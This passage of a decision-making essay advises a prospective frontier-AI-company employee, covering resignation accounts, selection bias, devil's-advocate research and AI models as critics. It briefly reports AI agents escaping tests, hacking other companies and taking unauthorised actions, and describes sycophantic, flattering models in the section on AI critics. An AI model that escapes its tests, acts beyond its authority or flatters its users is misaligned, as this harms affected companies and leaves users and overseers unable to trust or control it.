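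Marks also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. This supports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press, which outsiders would find hard to check.

Hubinger was more favourable to Anthropic than Coxon was. He said the company was "trying its best" and rated the danger from current models as low, according to AFP. Someone who believes both can think it reasonable to stay for now, on the grounds that there is still time to find a solution and the employer wants one.

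Coxon's research made models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks work on keeping models safe, so a person could consistently think Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay. But the type of work doesn't settle whether to stay, because Benton also worked on safety, with Hubinger as his manager, and decided he could do more elsewhere.

In the remarks that Nolan and AFP report, neither Hubinger nor Marks explains why he stays. Benton says that many safety researchers he knows want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. They believe that if the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if the companies continue, they may take part in enormous harm. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. Benton left, so his account is second-hand, and the people who stayed might put it differently.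 Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic, but he wrote them before he had done the job.

Many employees have asked for change without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that two companies later paused training, partly in response to this concern, while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions. If so, employees had some influence, though the incidents also gave the companies a strong reason to pause.

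*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported similar doubts that November. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

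OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

The article's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff. But the article is good evidence that some current employees are deeply worried, so a candidate shouldn't assume that those who stay are at ease.

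None of the people named here reports that their own work inside a company prevented a particular harm. Indirect evidence suggests that such work has some effect, since people ran the tests that Astra failed and argued for delaying Anthropic's pretraining. The public doesn't know who they were, or what would have happened if others had held their jobs. Failures of safety work are easier to document than successes, because an employee whose warning the company ignored can point to the incident that followed, while one who stops a bad release has no disaster to point to and may not be free to describe what happened.

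### What they could have foreseen

Hanneke marked each cause of failure as already known, possible to find out, or impossible to know yet. The same categories apply to the causes these people describe. The labels below are judgements about what a careful candidate could have learned before accepting, because most of these people have not published what they knew at the time.

| Cause | Who describes it | What a candidate could have learned before joining |
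|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes companies to hurry | Coxon, Benton, Marks | Already known |
| The people building AI think it could cause human extinction | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Known in outline; employees could have said how widely colleagues shared the fear |
| The company releases systems first and fixes problems later | Robinson | Possible to find out |
| Staff can't freely publish research on risks | Kokotajlo, Brundage | Possible to find out from current and former staff |
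| A team doesn't get the computing power it was promised | Leike | Impossible to know in advance, but a later recruit could have asked how much had arrived |
| AI agents break out of tests and hack other companies | Coxon, Benton, Robinson | Possible to imagine, but impossible to know when or how badly |

Robinson's case is the hardest to classify. He argues that trial and error guarantees failures. If he is right, anyone who understood the method could have predicted failures on their first day, but he could not have known in 2023 how capable the systems would become or how large the failures would be. A method that seems tolerable when mistakes are small can become intolerable when they are large, so a candidate should ask how a company's safety practices would work with a much more powerful model.

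Coxon knew more than most candidates when he joined Anthropic because he had done the same work at OpenAI. He could have foreseen that a more cautious company would still be racing. But the wave of hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 came after he had moved and gave him new evidence about how well companies could control their models. He may therefore have been reasonable both to join in the spring and to resign in September.

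A person who accepts an offer now can't call these things surprises, because agents have already escaped from tests and senior staff have said publicly that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence. An event that nobody could have predicted for Coxon now belongs on a candidate's page of known facts.

People also remember their old expectations badly. Someone who has just resigned may feel that the warning signs were always obvious, or may exaggerate how much the company has changed, because that makes the original decision look better. Coxon's view that Anthropic was more cautious is the clearest expectation in these accounts, but it comes from a report published after he left. A dated page like Hanneke's would be much better evidence.

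In their public accounts, the writers also say little about their own part in what went wrong. Coxon criticises two companies in detail in his thread but doesn't describe what his pretraining research contributed to their models. The published extracts from Robinson's essay cover OpenAI's culture but not whether he ever considered holding back one of the 12 reports. There may be good reasons, such as confidentiality or a wish to keep attention on the public danger. But these accounts help least with Hanneke's questions about what she did and what she could have refused. A candidate is more likely to get answers in a private conversation.

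### Why nobody can work out a rate of regret from these accounts

People who publish resignation letters are not a random sample of those who were hired, so their letters don't show whether most people regret taking these jobs. These writers felt strongly enough to leave, could afford to, and were willing to speak. A contented employee has little reason to write anything, and an unhappy one may keep quiet because of a contract, unvested shares or fear for their career. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whether or not they were justified, those dismissals could make other employees more careful about speaking.

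Suppose 10,000 people have worked at these companies, and there are 50 public accounts from people who regret it and 10 from people who don't. These invented figures are consistent with very different rates of regret among the 10,000.

| True rate of regret | How many who regret it publish | How many who don't regret it publish |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 of 1,000 (1 in 20) | 10 of 9,000 (1 in 900) |
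| 50% | 50 of 5,000 (1 in 100) | 10 of 5,000 (1 in 500) |
| 95% | 50 of 9,500 (1 in 190) | 10 of 500 (1 in 50) |

In general, let r be the share of people who regret the job, a the share of those people who publish, and b the share of everyone else who publish. The proportion of published accounts that express regret is then

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

Readers can count the published accounts, but they don't know a or b, so they can't solve for r. Reading more resignation letters doesn't help, because they come from the same unrepresentative group. The published accounts can also either overstate or understate how common regret is. In the last row, regret is even more common than they suggest, because most of the people who feel it keep quiet.

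Publicity distorts the picture further. Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why it spread when so many earlier warnings hadn't. In February 2026, Tech Brew counted at least four senior people who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week (*One exit after another*, 2026), including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who posted a two-page letter. No newspaper reports how many of their colleagues considered leaving that week but stayed.

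One resignation can also prompt another person to publish. Benton had planned to write about his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation led him to do so in September. Two accounts that appear in the same week therefore don't necessarily show a sudden change of opinion inside a company.

Descriptions by people who left without raising an alarm may be the most useful to a candidate, but they are uncommon. Calvin French-Owen wrote one after just over a year at OpenAI. Willison (2025) recommended it on a technology blog and had not seen such detail about the company's culture anywhere else. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in that year, and by the end of it French-Owen was among the longest-serving 30% of the staff. A candidate who relies on a friend's description from two years earlier may be hearing about the company as it was before most of its current employees joined.

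Surveys can avoid some of these problems if they ask the right people the right question. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey shows that worry about AI isn't confined to people who resign, but it doesn't measure regret, because a person can fear the technology and be glad to work on making it safer.

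To measure regret, researchers would need a list of everyone the companies hired in a given period, including those who have since left. They would have to promise anonymity and ask separately whether each person would take the job again and whether they think their work did more good than harm. They would also need answers from most people on the list, or the same selection problem would return.

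A candidate can do something similar on a small scale. They can use old papers and professional profiles to list everyone who worked on the team two years ago, instead of asking the recruiter for people to talk to. They can then try to reach everyone on the list, including those who moved to other teams or left without comment. Eight replies from a team of ten are better evidence about that team than the most widely read resignation letter, though they can't establish a rate of regret for the industry.

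## How to have critics argue against joining

A candidate who questions a team's former members still chooses the questions and interprets the answers. A red team takes away some of that control. Its members think the decision is or may be wrong, and they raise whatever they believe the candidate has missed.

### What critics add to a premortem

A premortem uses only what the writer already knows or can imagine. Hanneke imagined the training team asking for her tests, but she couldn't find out that way whether it was already using the tests her predecessors wrote. A former employee could tell her.

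Critics can also question assumptions so basic that the candidate doesn't notice making them. Hanneke assumes in all her failure histories that good tests protect the public as long as nobody misuses, shortens or delays them. She could write ten more without questioning that assumption, but a critic might object that a test protects nobody unless someone is prepared to stop the release when a model fails it.

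The Catholic Church made this kind of opposition an official duty in 1587. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, describes how a "devil's advocate" argued against each proposed saint, for instance by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. The Church eliminated the traditional position in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard instead from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, but decided that his argument was irrelevant.

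The name "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a red side played the Soviet forces. Intelligence agencies also took up the idea, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the CIA set up a "Red Cell" to challenge its own analysts. A military red team looks for weaknesses by acting as the enemy would, but a job offer has no enemy to imitate, so its critics have to look for weaknesses by arguing against it.

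The Church's official argued against a saint because that was his job, but Hitchens was an authentic dissenter, someone who argues against a plan because they believe it is wrong. Psychologists have tested whether this difference matters.

### Experiments with devil's advocates

Most of the research concerns groups working on business problems. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to reach a decision about a business case. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, they also propose a rival plan built on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. In the consensus method, the group talks until everyone agrees. Judges rated the assumptions and plans from both of the methods that created conflict higher than those from consensus.

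Three years later, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same advantage among fast-rising middle managers. People in the conflict groups also said they had re-examined their own assumptions more. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation in a companion paper, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations than the average of their members' individual ones, while consensus groups did not. Talking until everyone agreed seems to have kept the consensus groups from using some of what their abler members knew.

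A candidate usually decides alone, so it matters whether criticism also helps individuals. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments as finding that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't.

Researchers disagree about whether a critic should also offer a rival plan. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, and in 1989 the two methods did equally well. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) reports the reverse of the 1986 result with 25 groups, although the devil's-advocacy groups took longer to make a plan. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies and finds that experiments favour devil's advocacy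 while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that the field studies, unlike the experiments, involved managers who were leading real organisations. A candidate can't settle this from the evidence and may not need to, since a critic who prefers a particular alternative job will probably argue for it anyway.

Criticism can be unpleasant, and a candidate who takes a job after hard criticism may feel less sure about it than one who consulted only supporters, even if the decision is better. In both of Schweiger's experiments, members of the conflict groups accepted their group's decision less readily. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, found the opposite when they repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, and reported that participants found the debates exhilarating. But they studied only 16 groups of students and eight of managers,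 spread over four conditions.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Nemeth thinks devil's advocates fail because everybody knows they are acting. In Nemeth's first experiment, each participant discussed a personal-injury case by computer with what seemed to be three other people, whose messages the researchers had scripted. Every participant chose low compensation for the victim, below $150,000. In some groups, one of the supposed colleagues argued for a high award. The colleague always made the same arguments, but some participants learned that this was the colleague's real opinion, and others learned that the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate.

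Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position.

The second experiment, published in 2001, was a stricter test. Groups discussed a management problem, and one member, who was secretly working for the researchers, typed the same dissenting comments every time. In one version, the others knew that she believed the comments and that the experimenter had also asked her to play devil's advocate, but her sincerity didn't make the technique work. Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter believed her case and nobody had assigned it to her. Nemeth suggests that people think differently about someone who is playing a part, partly because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

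Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone reached the right answer. Participants also read scripted comments instead of having a real argument. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) warns that the effects may differ when people discuss their disagreements.

In an earlier experiment that did use real discussion, *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported the option it already preferred. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence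 helped explain the difference, which suggests that people search more fairly when a colleague's real doubts have made them less sure.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then tested whether disagreement leads to correct decisions. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student knew only some of the facts, and those facts made the best candidate look mediocre. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

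| What members thought before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 in the groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts. Its members told one another whom they preferred and chose that person. The benefit of disagreement when everyone was wrong is less certain than the table suggests, because the effect only just reached statistical significance and the researchers couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. The benefit of having a member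 who was right is much clearer.

These results favor authentic dissent over an assigned role, but they don't show that an assigned role is useless. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that teams with an assigned devil's advocate did much better on a hidden-profile murder mystery than teams without one. The researchers told the advocate to question assumptions and probe other people's thinking (Roberto 2012). The role may have worked because it drew out facts the team already had, which a scripted message on a screen can't do.

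Genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, which is one way to describe an employee staying too long. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment on dividing money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed beforehand and used a devil's advocate.

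Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers made different comparisons. Schweiger and his colleagues showed that a devil's advocate is better than a search for consensus, and Nemeth showed that an authentic dissenter is better than a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that a devil's advocate may help partly by giving the discussion a structure. If so, a candidate would benefit from an orderly procedure whoever the critics were.

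Deciding whether to take a job differs from the tasks these groups faced. Their members shared a goal and each had a say, whereas a candidate's critics have no vote and may want different things from the candidate. The hidden profiles also had a correct answer, but nobody can tell a candidate afterwards which choice was right.

### Choosing and inviting the critics

The procedure below is built from these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

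A candidate needs two or three critics who already believe that taking the job would be wrong. The best evidence of this belief is that they stated it before anyone asked. At least one critic, such as a former member of the team, should know things the candidate doesn't. Another should reject one of the candidate's premises, and to find that person the candidate often has to look beyond friends and colleagues.

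The wording of the invitation may matter. In Nemeth's second experiment, asking the dissenter to play devil's advocate removed the benefit even though she believed what she was saying. So Hanneke shouldn't write "Could you play devil's advocate about this offer?" She could write "I know you think people shouldn't take these jobs. I may take one, and I'd like you to try to talk me out of it." Hanneke then knows that the critic is giving their own view.

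Each critic gets the candidate's written reasons for joining, a description of the best alternative, and any terms of the offer the candidate is allowed to share. Critics who don't see the reasons argue against ones they imagine. The candidate should hold back the failure histories at first, because critics who read them may spend their time on dangers the candidate has already found.

Critics chosen because they oppose the job can't also serve as a poll. If Hanneke invites three of them, all three will oppose it whether it is good or terrible, so she shouldn't feel outvoted. She can learn about the job only from their facts and arguments.

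### The exchange

Before any criticism arrives, the candidate finds a judge who has no stake in the outcome and will later read both sides. The timing matters because Tetlock found that people reason with less bias if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves. The candidate also writes down how likely they are to accept, say 70%, so that they can't later misremember how sure they were.

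The critics should write separately, before any conversation, for the same reason that people in a premortem write in silence. A page is enough. They should put facts first and their verdict last, because the groups that failed at the pilot task tended to exchange preferences instead of information. For each main objection, they should also say what would persuade them to drop it. A critic might write, "I'd withdraw this if the head of testing had ever stopped a launch," which gives the candidate something to find out.

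Next, the candidate restates each critic's case until the critic accepts the restatement. Suppose one critic has written that testing protects nobody unless someone will stop a release. Hanneke replies, "You're worried that the company will misuse my tests." The critic says no, because the company could use perfect tests exactly as intended and still go ahead with the launch. Hanneke had turned an unfamiliar objection into one from her own failure histories, which she already knew how to answer. She tries again with "You think my job gives me no power over whether a model is released", and the critic accepts it.

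Chanin and Simko proposed a more demanding version for companies, in which two planning teams each argue for the other's recommendations. They hoped this would make the debate less partisan but had not tested it. A candidate could try it by presenting a critic's case aloud to a friend and taking questions.

The candidate answers only after this, again in writing. The honest replies to an objection are "you're right, and this is what I'll change", "I disagree, and this is why", and "I don't know, but I'll ask". A phone call can help clear up misunderstandings at this point, but the judge should see the written answer, because a fluent speaker can make a weak one sound good.

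The judge marks each objection as answered, unanswered, or dependent on a fact not yet known. They don't say whether the candidate should take the job, and they shouldn't total the marks, because one unanswered objection about serious harm can outweigh nine answered ones about working hours. It helps if the judge doesn't know which way the candidate is leaning. Hanneke can ask a former colleague from the bank who has no opinion about AI companies and is good at noticing when someone has changed the subject.

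All this fits into Hanneke's ten days. She sends the papers on the first day and asks for a page from each critic by the fourth. She spends the fifth and sixth on restatements and calls, writes her answers on the seventh, and gives everything to the judge on the eighth. That leaves two days to ask the company the remaining questions. Each critic spends perhaps two hours on it.

### A critic of declining

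One more person should argue that turning the job down would be a mistake, for the same reason that the candidate wrote a premortem on declining. Like the other critics, this person has to believe the argument and put it on a page, and the candidate has to restate and answer it. The recruiter and the future manager are poor choices, since filling the post is part of their job. Someone who does similar work at another company, or who declined such an offer and regrets it, would be better.

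Critics can hold a range of views rather than splitting into those for and those against. In the pilot experiment, groups with a single dissenter (44%) did about as well as groups in which all three members disagreed (43%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still recommend a wide range of opinion in practice, because people voice their doubts more easily when they aren't alone and a wider range is more likely to include someone who is right. For Hanneke, that could mean including a critic who thinks she should take neither job and work for a government testing body instead.

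### How a red team goes wrong

Choosing weak critics is the easiest way to ruin the exercise. A candidate who wants the job may invite a cousin who dislikes technology companies in general, rebut the cousin's arguments, and come away more confident. The candidate should therefore also ask every critic, "Who makes this case better than you do?" If two of them name the same person, the candidate should try to reach that person.

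Strong critics can also make a candidate more committed to the original view. The participants who faced Nemeth's devil's advocate seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along", and a candidate who treats the criticism as an obstacle to get past before signing may do the same. Nemeth has this doubt about red teams in general, because members who are only competing to defeat a plan may not believe what they say. One warning sign is that the candidate rebuts every criticism. If several capable people have spent hours on the decision and the candidate has neither changed anything nor found a question to ask the company, the candidate was probably defending a decision they had already made.

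Critics have interests too. Someone who resigned from the company may need to believe that resigning was right. The director of the nonprofit that wants to hire Hanneke benefits if she declines the company's offer, and so does a friend who would miss her if she moved. These interests don't make their arguments false, and excluding critics who have them would rule out nearly everyone who is well informed. Each critic can instead list their interests at the top of the page, including any shares they hold, so that Hanneke can check the claims that serve those interests.

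Confidentiality limits what the best-informed critics can say. A former employee may know why the company shortened a test but be legally unable to explain, so their case may lack its most important part. A candidate shouldn't press them, because the critic would face the consequences of a breach. It is safer to ask, "What would you want to find out if you were me?" The critic can answer by naming a subject without revealing anything about it, and the candidate can then ask the company. A refusal to answer is only weak evidence of a problem, because people also keep quiet about harmless things.

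Friends tend to soften what they think. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that disagreement is useless if nobody expresses it, and that people in organisations often hold back because they fear being judged or feel pressure to conform. Friends hold back out of kindness, but the candidate still doesn't hear the objection. Having them write their objections down helps a little. It also helps to ask them what they would tell a stranger with the same offer, or to have the judge collect their comments and pass them on without names, though with only three critics the candidate will probably guess who wrote what.

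Authentic dissent can also damage relationships. It tends to lengthen discussions and make groups less close, and here the critics are discussing whether a friend is about to do something wrong. A critic who has written a page against the job may feel insulted if the candidate takes the job. Hanneke should tell her critics at the start that she may accept anyway, and afterwards tell each one which of their points changed her plans.

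### AI models as critics

A language model is available at any hour, doesn't tire, and has no friendship to protect. Several recent experiments have tested such models in group discussions, with encouraging results, but that task is quite different from criticising one person's plan.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three people choose the best of three applicants for a university post in an online chat. As in the pilot experiment, each person held facts the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, a GPT-5 facilitator stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, nudge someone who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wasn't told which applicant was best. Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly. When it wrote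 to the whole group, 26 of 46 (57%) did, and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately.

The devil's advocate messages may account for only part of the improvement, since nearly everyone also saw summaries and some people got nudges. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right applicant, and the groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model helping people to agree.

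For a candidate, it matters more that the useful facts came from the people in the group and not from the model. The model helped them use what they already knew, but groups with the shared facilitator still mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best applicant, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups, likewise found that a GPT-4o facilitator increased the amount of information people shared by drawing in the least engaged members. A candidate alone with a chatbot has nobody else for it to draw in, so a model could do this job better in a call between Hanneke and her critics.

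In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a model whose only role was to disagree. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and a "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors' approval, and made one decision with the model and one without. The model argued against the leading view after about every eight messages. Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision at 5.89 out of 7 with the model and 5.31 without it, but the juniors didn't feel significantly safer about speaking. The researchers didn't check whether the decisions were any better, and satisfaction is a poor measure of decision quality, since Schweiger's managers made better decisions with methods that left them less willing to accept the result.

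None of these experiments compared a model with a person who sincerely disagreed. Nemeth's findings suggest that the model would do worse, because a chatbot asked to argue against a job is playing a part, and everybody knows it would argue for the job if asked. On the other hand, a candidate may find it easier to admit a mistake to a machine than to a rival, and either effect could matter more.

Models also tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. This happens partly because they are trained on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that support their own opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Asking for criticism doesn't necessarily fix the problem. If the candidate sounds enthusiastic about the job, the model may offer objections that are easy to answer, then praise the answers.

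A candidate can test for sycophancy in about half an hour. Hanneke writes two copies of her page, identical except that the first ends "I'm inclined to accept" and the second "I'm inclined to decline". She gives each copy to the model in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and asks how strong the case for accepting is on a scale from 0 to 100. Because answers vary, she repeats this five times with each copy. If the scores average 75 for the first copy and 40 for the second, the model is mostly repeating her own opinion. She should then leave out her inclination or present the plan as someone else's.

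A further conflict of interest arises if the prospective employer made the model. The company trained it, decided how it should behave, and benefits if good engineers accept its offers. Even if nobody told the model to recruit for the company, it might be biased because it learned more from the company's own account of its safety work than from anyone else's. It could also be biased against the company, if the developers took care that it wouldn't seem to promote them. Hanneke can check by changing the company's name to a competitor's and seeing whether the objections become harsher, though the model may recognise the company from other details, or the change may reflect real differences between the two companies.

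Using a competitor's model removes the most direct conflict of interest, but every frontier AI company still has some interest in people thinking such work is acceptable. If models from two or three developers, including one outside the frontier companies, raise the same objection, it probably doesn't come from one company's interests. The models may still share a blind spot because they learned from much of the same text.

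A model is more useful for checking the exchange than for replacing the people in it. It can collect published objections that none of the critics mentioned, though Hanneke has to check its facts. She should ask for these after the critics have written, so that the model's list doesn't shape theirs. The model can also compare a critic's page with her restatement and list what she left out, or find where she answered a different question from the one she was asked. She needs the critics' permission before she gives their pages to any model. A former employee's account of the testing team shouldn't go into a chatbot run by the company that employee left.

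## The case against joining, tested on a published decision

Hanneke has to find her own critics, but the strongest general arguments against taking these jobs are already published. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to many of them in November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic. He described the risks he was accepting, and readers told him where they thought he was wrong.

### Why some critics always say no

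Several software engineers have asked one critic whether to work at a frontier AI company, and the critic always answers "No". The critic argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that none of them is on course to control a system smarter than people. Joining a safety team doesn't avoid the problem, in the critic's view, because most of its work makes models easier to sell or gives the company an excuse to keep building bigger ones. Even research on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves depends on someone building those systems before anyone knows how to align them.

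The critic doubts that an insider could raise the alarm in time. The most sensitive information mostly goes to senior staff, and a whistleblower probably gets only one chance, because managers will then keep them away from important research. Insiders may therefore wait too long for clearer evidence. Coxon's resignation suggests this is too pessimistic, since it drew worldwide attention even though he had been at Anthropic for only four months. But he was warning about the whole industry, and outsiders might find it harder to judge a warning about one hidden danger.

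An employee who wanted to steer a company towards caution would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its commercial interests and withstand the reaction. The critic thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI have already tried this and failed. OpenAI's later decision to shelve its Astra launch suggests that the company sometimes puts caution ahead of its commercial interests.

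The critic also rejects joining in order to learn, arguing that anyone who can get a research job at one of these companies is already good enough to do useful research elsewhere. This argument is more convincing for an experienced researcher than for someone starting out in security or operations.

Candidates who say "better me than someone worse" have to believe that they would advance capabilities no more than the next candidate, that they would do more for safety, and that they couldn't do more good anywhere else. The combination is a little suspicious, because the candidate has to be ordinary at the harmful part of the job and unusually good at the helpful part. The combination is most believable when the job involves very little capabilities work.

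### The arithmetic of a small speed-up

Defenders of these jobs accuse critics of being fatalistic only about companies. One defender argued that if the companies have even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, a person who raised it to 20.01% would have done something incredible. A critic replied that the same person might also shorten the time available to researchers at nonprofits. The critic supposed that those researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time, and said that joining does net harm if it lowers that chance by at least 0.0025 percentage points.

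The critic didn't show the working, but the figure follows from two assumptions: that success by either group is enough, and that the groups' chances are independent. Let c be the companies' chance of success and n the outsiders' chance. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − n).

If a new employee raises c by a small amount Δc and lowers n by a small amount Δn, this chance changes by about

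(1 − n)Δc − (1 − c)Δn.

With the critic's figures, the employee adds 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002 percentage points. A loss of 0.0025 points among the outsiders subtracts 0.8 × 0.0025, also 0.002, so the two cancel. The break-even point depends heavily on how likely the outsiders are to succeed.

| Outsiders' chance of success | Loss to outsiders that cancels the employee's 0.01-point gain |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0025 points |
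| 20% | 0.01 points |
| 5% | about 0.012 points |

These amounts are far too small to measure. If each extra month raised the outsiders' chance by one percentage point, powerful AI arriving just under two hours sooner would lower it by 0.0025 points. The adviser's estimate that one more researcher adds a six-thousandth to the field's effort implies, roughly, that each year of that researcher's work brings powerful AI forward by an hour and a half. An average capabilities researcher would therefore cancel the gain in about 15 months. A safety researcher who sped things up a tenth as much would need more than 12 years.

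All these inputs are guesses, and the formula's assumptions are also doubtful. A nonprofit's solution may be useless unless a company adopts it, and another defender thought companies need their own alignment researchers to adopt one. The critic answered that if outsiders ever wrote a reliable manual, the engineers who build the models could follow it. Companies also publish some of their safety research, so an employee might help the outsiders as well as hurt them.

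The defender eventually concluded that the two disagreed about which group could solve alignment, and that the speed-up mattered much less. The defender expected a solution to look like ordinary work on training models, which companies do best. The critic suspected that many people believe this because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. The defender had heard people say the same about those with pleasant research jobs at nonprofits, and found the argument unconvincing in both cases.

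### Bengio's letter

In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He explains that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a way to prevent it. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he realised the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks.

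Bengio calls this motivated reasoning and describes the motive as love of the work. He was writing from memory, years later and after changing his mind, so his old reasons may now seem weaker to him than they did at the time. But he has little to gain from admitting the error.

He concedes that people have "real reasons to continue" at the companies, especially their access to information and resources that the public lacks. He still thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate it in time.

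Bengio's argument that the companies are unprepared is more convincing than his argument that a particular safety researcher should leave. The companies would struggle to continue if everyone who received the letter resigned, but he addresses his call to leave to people who prioritise safety. If only they go, the companies keep the staff who worry least. Bengio could answer that the departures would pressure governments and give safer projects the people they need.

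He also has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter is partly an invitation to work on projects like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. That funding makes leaving more practical than it was when outside money was scarcer, but a candidate should examine LawZero's plan as critically as a company's.

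Nobody who stayed at a frontier AI company appears to have published a full reply to Bengio. The closest is Evan Hubinger's response to Coxon a month earlier. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Bengio wouldn't need to persuade Hubinger of the danger, so any disagreement between them must be about what an individual should do about it.

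### Whether the careful should keep building

The blogger Scott Alexander, who doesn't work at one of the companies, made a fuller case for carrying on when he argued against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, describes SURA in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under SURA, an employee who thinks their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should stop working there immediately and explain their concerns to the media and governments.

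Alexander also supports a global pause, but wants to keep a fallback he calls plan C. As Buterin summarises it, the more careful companies would build dangerously powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before a less careful competitor caught up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate, because both groups think powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should get there first. A candidate who finds plan C convincing can ask whether it would still convince them if an employee of the company they trust least proposed it.

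Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should normally stop, and needs "a damn good reason" not to. By this rule, a candidate should decline to join a capabilities team if the arguments for and against seem about equal. It is less clear how the rule applies to a job testing models for danger, because people can disagree about whether a tester is helping to build the models.

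### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

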